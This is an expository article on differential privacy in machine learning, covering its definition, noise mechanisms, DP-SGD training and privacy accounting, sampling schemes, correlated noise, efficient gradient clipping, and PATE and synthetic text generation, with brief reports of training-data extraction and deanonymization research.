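# Differential privacy in machine learning, and its interaction with robustness and strategic users

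## What a privacy guarantee promises about a trained model

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a computation releases, whether the computation counts hospital patients or trains a neural network. Whoever runs the computation adds a measured amount of randomness, so that an outsider who sees the result cannot tell with confidence whether a particular record was in the data. The same limit applies to a false record, so DP also appears in research on corrupted data and on people who lie about themselves.

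The definition dates from a 2006 conference paper, which called it "indistinguishability". The revised journal version, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), credits Michael Schroeder with the name "differential privacy". The US Census Bureau and several large technology companies have since used DP. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a survey written mostly at Google, DP has become the usual way to state formally what a machine learning model may reveal about its training data.

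### What models and statistics give away

Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, prompted open models whose training data included the Enron emails, a large archive of messages from an energy company. One model, GPT-J, produced 374 email addresses from its training data. Leakage grew with model size and with how often an address occurred in the text.

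Commercial systems have safeguards against this, with uneven results. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 to reproduce 70.3%, without bypassing any safeguard (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). A bestseller is an extreme case, presumably because so many copies and quotations of it circulate. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered a tenth of the text or less.

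A model can also expose someone without reproducing their data. In a membership inference attack, an outsider guesses whether a given record was in the training data. If everyone in the data has cancer, correctly guessing that someone's record was included reveals that they have cancer. Published statistics carry the same risk. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes genome studies that published only the frequencies of genetic variants among their patients, on the assumption that such averages were harmless. However, someone who has a person's genome can, in principle, use the frequencies to work out whether that person was among the patients. After this was discovered, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust ended public access to these data.

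Deleting names does not solve the problem, because the remaining details often identify a person. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. As Dwork and Roth recount, Sweeney also found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymised" hospital data with the voter roll, and two other researchers identified Netflix subscribers by comparing their viewing histories with public film ratings. Such matching used to require structured data or a patient investigator, but with language models it no longer does. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) tested agents on the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agents correctly named 67% of the users, and nine in ten of the names they gave were right. These users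 had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide.

Restricting queries to large groups also fails to protect individuals. An attacker can ask how many people in a database carry the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X carry it, and the difference reveals Mr X's status. A gatekeeper could watch for such pairs of questions, but a refusal can itself reveal information, and if the query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure for spotting every dangerous pair. In general, overly accurate answers to too many questions let an attacker reconstruct most of the database, whatever method its owner uses to protect it. Any real protection therefore requires some inaccuracy, and DP gives a way to decide how much.

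### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm M, which takes a dataset and produces an output, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr is the probability over M's own randomness. The definition makes no assumption about where the data came from or what an attacker already knows. S can be any event someone might worry about, such as "the model completes this sentence with Alice's phone number". Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the probability of that event with Alice's record and its probability without it. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, so privacy is perfect but the output is useless. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by about 11%, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor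 of 22,026. The limit holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped in the formula.

Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance in the guarantee. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure DP. Suppose an algorithm publishes each record in full with probability one in a thousand. Any one person's presence changes the probabilities by only 0.001, but on a database of a million people the algorithm exposes about a thousand of them. Dwork and colleagues use an example of this kind to explain why their definition limits the ratio of probabilities and not the difference. The chance of publishing Alice's record is zero without Alice and positive with her, so no finite ε can bound the ratio. The algorithm still satisfies the looser definition with δ = 0.001. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore repeat the standard advice to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. They add that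 the common algorithms do not fail in this catastrophic way, because when the stated ε does not hold for them, a somewhat larger one does.

Definitions of neighbouring datasets also vary between papers. In most, one dataset has one more record than the other. In some, one record is replaced by another, which amounts to a removal plus an addition, so a guarantee with the same ε is roughly twice as strong. Anyone comparing two published values of ε has to check which definition each uses.

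The simplest DP algorithm is four decades older than the definition of DP. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. In the version that Dwork and colleagues give, each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At ε = 1, someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" about 73% of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says it about 27% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is exactly e, the most that ε = 1 allows.

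A single "yes" is now weak evidence that someone evaded tax, but the analyst can still estimate the number of evaders because she knows how often answers flip. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people have evaded tax. About 219 of them will say "yes", as will about 188 of the other 700, for a total of nearly 408. If nobody had evaded tax, the analyst would expect 269. Each evader adds 0.46 to the expected total (0.73 minus 0.27), so she divides the surplus over 269 by 0.46 and gets an estimate of about 300, with a standard error of about 30 people.

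For a person in the data, ε is easiest to understand as a limit on how much the model can change an observer's odds that the person's record was used in training. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that Alice's record was in the training data at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Under pure DP, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, as long as the observer's beliefs about everyone else's data do not depend on whether Alice's record is included. At ε = 1, the odds rise to at most 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. At ε = 8, they can reach 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

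| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | Highest probability, starting from 1% | Highest probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

These figures are upper bounds that hold even for an attacker who knows every other record and has only one thing left to find out. Most real attackers know far less. Still, at ε = 8 the formula alone rules out very little. The same limit applies to statistical tests for membership. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of the people who were not in the data can correctly flag at most 14% of those who were.

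There is no agreed threshold for a good ε. Ponomareva and colleagues treat values up to 1 as strong protection, values up to 10 as reasonable for many machine learning models, and anything higher as weak or no formal protection. They acknowledge that the limit of 10 reflects what practitioners can achieve without losing too much accuracy, and that it may look dubious from the definition alone. In *Prior-itizing Privacy*, Kazan and Reiter (2023) propose that an agency first decide how much risk of disclosure it will accept, in terms of an observer's probability after the release, and then derive ε from that. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies this kind of analysis to the 2020 US Census, shows that a guarantee can also be tailored to the particular inference an attacker is trying to make, which gives more information than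 a single number.

### Noise, budgets and groups

To hide the effect of one record, an analyst has to know how large that effect can be. The sensitivity of a quantity is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets. A headcount has a sensitivity of 1. So does a histogram, however many bars it has, because each person adds to only one bar. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity, because there is no upper limit on a person's income, so analysts clip the data by capping each contribution at a chosen limit and accept the resulting distortion. *Whose data is it anyway* (2024), a talk on DP for surveys, points out that changing one record in a weighted survey can also change the weights of other records, so weighted estimates need more noise.

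The Laplace mechanism protects a number by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, a curve that peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. Removing one record shifts the noisy result's curve by at most the sensitivity, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as pure DP requires. For a headcount at ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, regardless of the database's size.

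Machine learning more often uses the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise and needs a positive δ. For ε below 1, the classical formula sets the standard deviation at S√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where S is the sensitivity measured as a straight-line distance. For a single number, this is more noise than Laplace. For a long list of numbers, it can be much less, because Laplace noise scales with the sum of the changes in the list, which can be much larger than the straight-line distance. If one record can change each of 10,000 numbers by 1, the sum is 10,000 and the distance is 100. With δ at one in a million, the Laplace noise on each number is then about 27 times as large as the Gaussian noise.

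The exponential mechanism handles questions whose answer is not a number, such as which of several model designs works best. It gives every option a score based on the data and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε × score / 2Δ), where Δ is the sensitivity of the score. For example, suppose two options have 60 and 50 votes and ε is 0.5. One voter can change a score by at most 1, so Δ is 1, and the more popular option is about 12 times as likely to be picked.

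Any computation on a private output has the same ε and δ, provided it does not use the data again. This property is called post-processing. Because of it, an attacker cannot weaken the guarantee with a cleverer analysis or a faster computer. Post-processing also explains how a neural network can be private. If the sequence of updates made during training satisfies DP, so do the finished model and every sentence it later produces.

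Repeated use of the same data weakens the protection. Under the basic composition rule, the ε values of successive analyses add up, and so do the δ values. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish statistics at ε = 1, a patient of both has a guarantee of ε = 2, even if the hospitals don't coordinate. Data holders can therefore set a limit on total ε, called a privacy budget, and stop answering questions when they reach it. If each analysis covers a separate group of people, the overall ε is only the largest of the individual values. Training a network involves thousands of steps on the same data, so simple addition would give a total too high to be useful. Practitioners instead use tighter accounting methods such as zero-concentrated DP (zCDP).

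Group privacy extends the guarantee from one record to several. Under pure DP, a guarantee of ε for one record implies kε for any k records together. If δ is positive, it also grows, to k × e^(kε) × δ. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each training example. For a user who contributed 20 examples, the guarantee weakens to ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is almost no protection. Group privacy is also why ε cannot be as vanishingly small as cryptographers would like. If ε were far below 1/n, replacing all n records would barely change the output, so nobody could learn much from it.

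### Who adds the noise, and what counts as a record

In the central model of DP, a trusted party collects the raw data, runs the computation and adds noise before releasing anything. In the local model, people randomise their own data before sending them, as in randomised response, so they do not have to trust the collector. The local model is much less accurate. In the tax survey above, local randomisation at ε = 1 gave a standard error of about 30 people in 1,000, whereas a trusted collector could have added Laplace noise to the true count, for a standard error of about 1.4. The gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of people surveyed. In distributed methods, each device adds a little noise and a secure protocol reveals only the total. These methods recover much of the lost accuracy, but they are mainly practical where the data are already spread across many devices.

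Most private training of machine learning models uses the central model of DP, which leaves the raw data in one place. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the US standards agency's advice on how to judge claims about DP, and one of its examples is a vendor's promise that its software will make re-identification impossible. DP limits what the released results reveal, but Near and colleagues warn that it does not necessarily protect the stored data if someone hacks the server.

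Every DP guarantee also depends on its unit of privacy, which is what counts as one record. In a table of patients the natural unit is a patient, but training data for language models have no obvious unit. The standard method protects one row of a training batch, a stretch of text whose length engineers usually choose for reasons other than privacy. A guarantee of ε = 2 for 32 tokens (words or parts of words) is considerably weaker than ε = 2 for 128 tokens, and neither provides much assurance to someone who wrote thousands of messages. User-level DP counts everything from one user as a single record. This matches what most people would expect privacy to mean, but it generally reduces accuracy more.

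Companies sometimes choose a unit in between. Facebook released statistics on people's movements with ε = 2, where the unit was one user's data for one day. That figure is misleading on its own, because for a user who appears on thirty days, the general bound for the month is ε = 60.

### What the guarantee does not cover

DP does not hide facts about a population. Dwork (2011) illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms Mary, but the researchers would have reached it without her, so the harm does not come from her taking part. A stricter promise that nobody will learn anything new about Mary would rule out useful research. Cryptography can keep a message from an eavesdropper while the intended reader learns it, but in data analysis the reader and the eavesdropper may be the same person.

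Facts that appear in many records also get little protection. If a phone number occurs in 500 emails and the guarantee is ε = 1 for each email, the guarantee for the number is only ε = 500. This is a serious limitation for language models, which are most likely to memorise repeated text. Removing duplicates from the training data helps, but provides no guarantee of its own.

Even user-level DP covers only what Alice wrote, not what her friends wrote about her. Ponomareva and colleagues cite this difficulty of finding the right unit for text as one reason DP does not fully match what people expect when they share something in writing. The guarantee also applies only to data that went through the private computation. If a company takes a model trained on web pages without DP and trains it further on customer emails with DP, the guarantee covers the customers but not the people on the web pages.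 DP in training also does not protect people whose posts a model processes afterwards. The agents that Lermen and colleagues tested worked from text in their input, so private training of the underlying model would not have kept the Hacker News users anonymous.

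## Training with clipped and noisy gradients

For some simple models, such as logistic regression, a developer can train in the ordinary way and then add noise to the finished parameters. This works because there is a proved limit on how far one example can move them. Nobody has proved a useful limit of this kind for neural networks, so developers add the noise during training instead. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues adapted to deep networks in 2016. It works for any model trained with gradients.

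### One step of DP-SGD

A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter of the model. It gives the direction in which the model's error on an example rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples at each step. DP-SGD limits the length of each gradient before averaging, and then adds noise. One step goes as follows:

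1. Put each of the n training examples in the batch independently, with probability q = B/n, so that the batch has B examples on average. This is Poisson sampling.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
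6. Divide by B and update the parameters.

With C = 1, for example, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is.

Clipping has to come before the noise because a gradient can have any length. A mislabelled or very unusual example may produce an enormous one, so the unclipped sum, like a sum of incomes, has no finite sensitivity. After each gradient is clipped to length at most C, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. How well noise with standard deviation σC hides that change depends on the noise multiplier σ, not on C. Clipping only the batch average would not work, because one example with a gradient a thousand times longer than the rest could still determine the average's direction. Step 6 divides by the planned batch size B, not the number of examples actually drawn, because that number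 depends on whether Alice's record is in the data.

Clipping also distorts training because examples with long gradients count for less, so the average gradient can point in the wrong direction. DP-SGD has no general guarantee of reaching a good solution in deep networks. Ponomareva and colleagues describe proofs that it converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the distribution of gradients is symmetric. In one experiment, the distribution was nearly symmetric for small image classifiers.

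The same method can protect users instead of examples. In federated learning, which trains a shared model on data from many people's devices, each device can run several training steps on its own data. The system then clips each device's total change to the model and adds noise to the sum of the clipped changes.

The standard calculation gives a guarantee that holds even if an attacker sees every noisy gradient, although most developers release only the final model. Hiding the intermediate steps strengthens the guarantee for some simple models, but a result by Annamalai, cited in *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), shows that it does not do so in general.

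### Why batches have to be large

A list of d independent Gaussian numbers, each with standard deviation σC, has a length of about σC√d. With C = 1, σ = 1 and a million parameters, the noise in the sum has length 1,000. Dividing by the batch size B reduces this to 1 at B = 1,000 and to 0.01 at B = 100,000. The average of the clipped gradients has length at most 1, and usually much less because different examples' gradients point in different directions. At B = 1,000, the noise is longer than the average gradient in almost every step. Some of the noise cancels out over many steps, but every extra step uses up privacy budget.

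A larger batch also uses each example more often, which weakens privacy somewhat. Ponomareva and colleagues still advise that increasing the batch size is usually more efficient than relying on the extra privacy from small batches.

Training with DP can require very large batches. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model of one billion parameters that was trained with DP from the start. Training ran for 100,000 steps, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 530 million tokens per step. With a noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise in each averaged gradient had a length of about 0.04C. Each of 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time and did this 64 times before every update. This technique, called gradient accumulation, lets developers use batches far larger than their hardware can hold at once.

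### Adding up the privacy cost

Random sampling strengthens each step's privacy guarantee, because an attacker who does not know which batches contained a particular record cannot be sure that a given step used it. Suppose a step gives a pure DP guarantee of ε to the examples in its batch, and each example enters the batch with probability q. The step's guarantee for the whole dataset is then ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With q = 1%, an ε of 1 falls to 0.017, but an ε of 8 falls only to 3.4, so sampling helps much less when the step adds little noise.

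Adding up the ε values of thousands of training steps greatly overstates the total privacy loss. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with Alice's record to its probability without it. In most steps this loss is far below the step's ε, and sometimes it is negative, meaning that the output is more likely without her record. The losses therefore partly cancel, and their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Researchers have developed several measures of privacy that account for this.

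Rényi DP limits an average over all possible outputs. If P and Q are the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, the Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

A higher α, which must be above 1, gives more weight to rare outputs that reveal a lot. Limits at the same α add up from step to step. If they total r, then ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). Accounting software tries many values of α and reports the lowest ε.

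Zero-concentrated DP (zCDP) replaces this set of limits with a single number ρ, by requiring that D_α be at most ρα for every α above 1. Gaussian noise with multiplier σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²), and the ρ values of successive steps add up. Putting ρα in place of r in the conversion above and choosing the best α gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Gaussian DP, introduced by Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su, compares the attacker's task with a guessing game. The player sees one number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and has to guess whether the curve is centred on 0 or on μ. An algorithm satisfies Gaussian DP with parameter μ if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as this game. One step with noise multiplier σ has μ = 1/σ, and k such steps have μ = √k/σ.

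The choice of method can greatly change the reported ε. The table shows the results for 100 steps that each use the entire dataset, with σ = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁶ in every row.

| Accounting method | Total over 100 steps | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up ε from the classical Gaussian formula | 100 × 0.305 | 30.5 |
| zCDP | ρ = 0.125 | 2.75 |
| Gaussian DP | μ = 0.5 | 2.25 |

The Gaussian DP figure is exact in this case, but even an exact ε leaves out useful information. At μ = 0.5, a membership test that wrongly flags 5% of outsiders can correctly flag at most 13% of the people in the data. Someone who knew only that ε = 2.25 could conclude only that the test correctly flags at most 47%. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) cites a recent proposal by Gómez and colleagues to report guarantees as Gaussian DP.

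With random sampling, the total privacy loss is no longer exactly Gaussian. By a central limit theorem, many small steps together approximate Gaussian DP, with μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) for T steps. This approximation is not a guarantee, and it can fail badly when the noise multiplier σ is low. With VaultGemma's settings, it gives an ε of roughly 0.3, whereas the developers' accounting software gave 2. The two differ because rare, very revealing outputs matter most when δ is as small as 10⁻¹⁰.

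Modern software therefore calculates the whole distribution of the privacy loss numerically. Ponomareva and colleagues compare this method with Rényi DP for a million examples, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the numerical method gives ε = 0.59 and Rényi DP gives 1.2. After 100 epochs, they give 4.62 and 4.95, so in this setting the choice of method matters much less for long runs.

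### Shuffled batches and the wrong guarantee

These calculations assume Poisson sampling, but most training software shuffles the data, divides them into batches of equal size and processes the batches in order. Abadi and colleagues did this too, and wrote that they assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many later developers also trained with shuffled batches but reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

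Poisson sampling can give a much stronger privacy guarantee than shuffling. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) calculated the guarantees for a single epoch of 10,000 steps with δ = 10⁻⁶. At σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and at least 10.994 with shuffling. Without any shuffling, ε is 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection here. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

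Shuffling is weaker than Poisson sampling because the other records can reveal which batch contains Alice's record. If every batch has exactly 100 records, Alice's batch contains only 99 others. Suppose that each of the other records lowers its batch's sum by 1. A batch without Alice's record then sums to −100, while the other records in Alice's batch sum to −99, so her batch stands out even if her record contributes nothing. If the noise is low, the attacker can tell which step to examine, and the benefit of random sampling disappears. With Poisson sampling, Alice's record does not take another record's place, so the other records don't reveal which batch it is in.

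This example uses data chosen to reveal as much as possible, and shuffled training on ordinary data may leak less. But ε must hold in the worst case, so a developer who shuffles cannot claim the ε calculated for Poisson sampling.

The shuffling gap persists over several epochs. *Scalable DP-SGD* also tested its practical effect by predicting clicks on 46 million online advertisements. With the same amount of noise, shuffled and Poisson batches produced about equally good models. At low ε, shuffling needs more noise for the same guarantee, so its models were worse. Shuffling did slightly better at high ε, where Poisson sampling needs more noise.

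Poisson sampling is inconvenient mainly because batch sizes vary, and some AI chips require every batch to have the same shape. One solution is to set a maximum size, drop examples at random from batches that exceed it, and pad smaller batches with blank records. VaultGemma's developers did this, and blank records made up less than 2% of each batch. Their hardware had room for 524,288 sequences, nearly nine standard deviations above the average batch size, so they almost never had to drop any.

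Often dropping examples from full batches weakens the privacy guarantee. When a batch is full, removing Alice's record lets another one in, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C. The privacy calculations also assume that batch sizes stay secret, but in federated learning the server can often count the messages it receives. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, address both problems by adding a random number of blank records before any examples are dropped. An observer then cannot tell whether a batch contains Alice's record or one more blank. In their experiments, this raised ε by less than 1% once the average number of blanks equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which is roughly 100 for batches of about 10,000.

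Random allocation, also called balls-in-bins sampling, assigns each example to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. As in shuffling, every example takes part equally often, but the examples are assigned independently and batch sizes vary, so Alice's record does not displace anyone else's. In January 2026, *DP-λCGD* described Poisson sampling as the scheme with the strongest known guarantees, but later work has found random allocation slightly better.

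Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, show why. When noise is low, the privacy loss depends mainly on how often training uses an example, which varies by chance under Poisson sampling. If the average is 10 times, about one example in 300 is used 20 times or more. Fixing the number of uses removes these cases, and in more than 60 realistic settings it reduced the noise needed by up to 9.6%. When noise is high, the two schemes perform equally well.

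Until recently, the guarantee for random allocation was also slow to calculate accurately. In one case discussed in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026), an accurate result typically took more than an hour. The paper's new method does the central calculation in 0.012 seconds and lowers the proved ε from 0.985 to 0.92 for the same noise.

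### Noise that cancels out

Some systems cannot sample at random. Phones typically join federated training when they are charging and on wifi, so the server cannot choose freely among them. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for this situation, DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which accepts data in any order.

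DP-FTRL adds noise to running totals of the gradients. In basic gradient descent, the model at any step depends only on its starting point and the sum of the updates so far. If each update has independent noise, the noise in that sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 1,024 steps it is 32 times the noise of a single step.

The original version of DP-FTRL keeps a tree of noisy subtotals. With eight steps, it stores a noisy sum for each single step, for each of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, for steps 1–4 and 5–8, and for all eight. The total for the first seven steps needs three of these sums, those for steps 1–4, steps 5–6 and step 7. With 1,024 steps, no running total needs more than ten. Each gradient enters eleven sums, so each sum needs √11 times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee as adding independent noise to each step. The noise in a running total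 is therefore at most √10 × √11, or about 10.5, times the independent noise for one step, compared with 32 times if independent noise were added at all 1,024 steps.

The difference between two successive running totals is a noisy estimate of one gradient. Each estimate is noisier than a noisy gradient in DP-SGD, but the model depends on the total, where the noise in later estimates partly cancels the noise in earlier ones.

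Matrix factorisation extends this idea beyond trees. Let G be a table with one row for each step's gradient sum, and let A be the matrix for which AG gives the running totals. The developer writes A as a product LR and computes

L(RG + Z) = AG + LZ,

where Z is independent Gaussian noise. R determines how much one gradient can change the protected quantities, and therefore how much noise Z has to contain. L determines how that noise builds up in the totals. Independent noise corresponds to L = A, with R leaving the gradients unchanged. At the other extreme, R = A and the developer adds fresh noise to each running total. Both extremes have a worst error that grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a good factorisation between them does much better.

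The computing time needed to find the best factorisation used to grow with the cube of the number of steps. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) derived a near-optimal formula that avoids this, and proved that correlated noise improves on ordinary DP-SGD for certain learning problems. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) reports that companies have since used such methods on a global scale. DP-λCGD combines correlated noise with a form of random sampling called random allocation.

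When a user takes part more than once, the noise needed depends on how often they take part and how far apart the steps are. In the eight-step tree, a user who takes part in steps 1 and 2 affects three subtotals twice, while one who takes part in steps 1 and 5 affects only the grand total twice. The overall change, measured as a straight-line distance, is √14 times C in the first case and √10 times C in the second, so taking part in steps 1 and 2 requires 18% more noise.

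The effect can be much greater in large systems. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) compares two ways of training a language model for Google's phone keyboard, both with 5,000 rounds and 6,500 devices per round. In the older system, a device could take part up to eight times, at least 561 rounds apart. The newer system collects the encrypted data first and then schedules when to use it, so each device took part at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. This reduced the noise multiplier needed for a guarantee of ρ = 0.232 (ε ≤ 3.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶) from 9.54 to 5.16.

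The schedule also limits how much training is worthwhile. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 used per round, using every upload once takes about 1,800 rounds, so 5,000 rounds require up to three uses of each. Training long enough to require a fourth use would cause a sudden jump in the noise, so Daly and colleagues recommend stopping just before such a jump.

### The cost of clipping each example

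Ordinary training computes a batch's total gradient directly, because this is faster than computing each example's gradient separately, but DP-SGD needs the length of every example's gradient. Storing the gradients of 32 examples for a model with a billion parameters would take 32 billion numbers. Early software often processed examples one at a time, which could make training many times slower. Better software has reduced this slowdown considerably, and Ponomareva and colleagues report one implementation in which per-example gradients added only 25% to the running time.

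Much of the saving comes from calculating the length of each example's gradient without computing the gradient itself. In a simple fully connected layer, this length equals the length of the layer's input multiplied by the length of the error signal passed back to the layer. The software then reduces the weight of examples with long gradients and computes the total in a second backward pass, which gives the same result as clipping each gradient separately.

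Text complicates clipping because each example contains many tokens whose contributions to the gradient overlap. Fast gradient clipping therefore computes each example's full gradient, but only for one layer at a time. Ghost clipping avoids computing these gradients by comparing every pair of tokens, which saves memory for short texts but not for long ones. According to *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026), efficient clipping methods typically assume that the squared gradient lengths from different groups of parameters add up. This assumption fails when a model uses the same parameters in two places, as many language models do for their input and output vocabularies.

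*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gradient's length instead. The method multiplies the gradient by a narrow random matrix, without forming the gradient, and measures the much smaller result. The table applies the paper's formulas to the largest linear layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, with texts of 4,096 tokens.

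| Method | Extra numbers stored per example |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient clipping | 16.8 million |
| Ghost clipping | 33.6 million |
| Randomised clipping | 0.13 million, plus 0.26 million for the whole batch |

An estimate is sometimes too low, which leaves the clipped gradient longer than C. Ullah and colleagues account for this by including the worst-case distribution of such errors in the privacy calculation. At ε = 0.7, the noise multiplier must rise only from 4.073 to 4.354, or about 7%. Peak memory for the layer fell by 39%, and the savings are largest for long texts. At ε = 2 and ε = 9, the resulting models performed about as well as those trained with exact clipping, but the experiments covered only this one small model.

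For larger models, *Private Training Large-Scale Models with Efficient DP-SGD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that computes, clips and sums gradients in a single operation, so it computes each gradient only once. On four GPUs, the method trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama at 90% of the speed of non-private training, without using more memory. However, it clips each layer separately, so an example with a long gradient in one layer and short ones elsewhere may lose information that clipping the whole gradient would have kept.

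## Private labels, synthetic data and published statistics

With DP-SGD, whoever trains the model needs the raw records and special software. Another option is to train in the ordinary way and add noise only to what the data holder releases, such as labels, artificial records or tables of counts. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so anyone can then use that output as often as they like without further privacy loss.

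### Noisy votes on labels

PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, protects labels. It needs a supply of public examples that nobody has labelled, and works as follows:

1. Divide the private records into groups that do not overlap, and train an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each group.
2. Run every teacher on a public example and count how many teachers choose each label.
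3. Add Laplace noise to every count and keep only the label with the highest noisy count.
4. Repeat this for a limited number of public examples, train a new model, called the student, on the results, and release only the student.

Alice's record is in only one teacher's group, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from one label to another changes two counts by 1 each, so noise with a scale of 20 gives ε = 0.1 per label. If 220 of 250 teachers classify an image as a 7 and the other 30 as a 1, the noise reverses the result about once in 4,600 times. If the vote is 130 to 120, the runner-up wins 38% of the time.

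If privacy losses are simply added, 100 labels at ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of 10. Near-unanimous votes add much less, because one vote could hardly have changed the winner. Using 250 teachers on a standard collection of handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues calculated a total ε of 2.04 for 100 labels, and the student classified 98% of new images correctly. Abadi and colleagues' version of DP-SGD had reached 95% at ε = 2. However, PATE's student also learned from thousands of unlabelled images of the same kind, which DP-SGD did not have. The lower ε also depends on how the teachers voted, which is private information, so publishing that ε can leak a little.

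PATE suits tasks with few possible labels and enough private data to train hundreds of separate teachers. It is poorly suited to generating text, where a model chooses each word from tens of thousands.

Private prediction adds randomness to each answer instead of training a student. To generate text this way, a developer can put different private records into separate prompts, average the model's predictions for the next word across the prompts, and pick a word at random according to the averaged probabilities. The privacy loss typically grows with the length of the text, as *MAPLE* (2026) points out, because every new word draws on the private records again. A service that answers questions this way eventually uses up its privacy budget, whereas a PATE student can answer any number of them without further privacy loss.

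### Two ways to make synthetic text

Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble the private ones. One way to make them is to fine-tune a language model on the private texts with DP-SGD and then sample texts from it, as in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022). Other developers can train on the samples with ordinary methods.

The other way, Private Evolution, involves no training and works with any model that outsiders can query. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) adapts it from images to text. The developer first has a language model write random samples, such as restaurant reviews. For each private text, software gives one vote to the sample with the closest embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The developer then adds noise to the vote counts, draws samples in proportion to the noisy counts,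 and has the model write variations of them. The next round starts with those variations.

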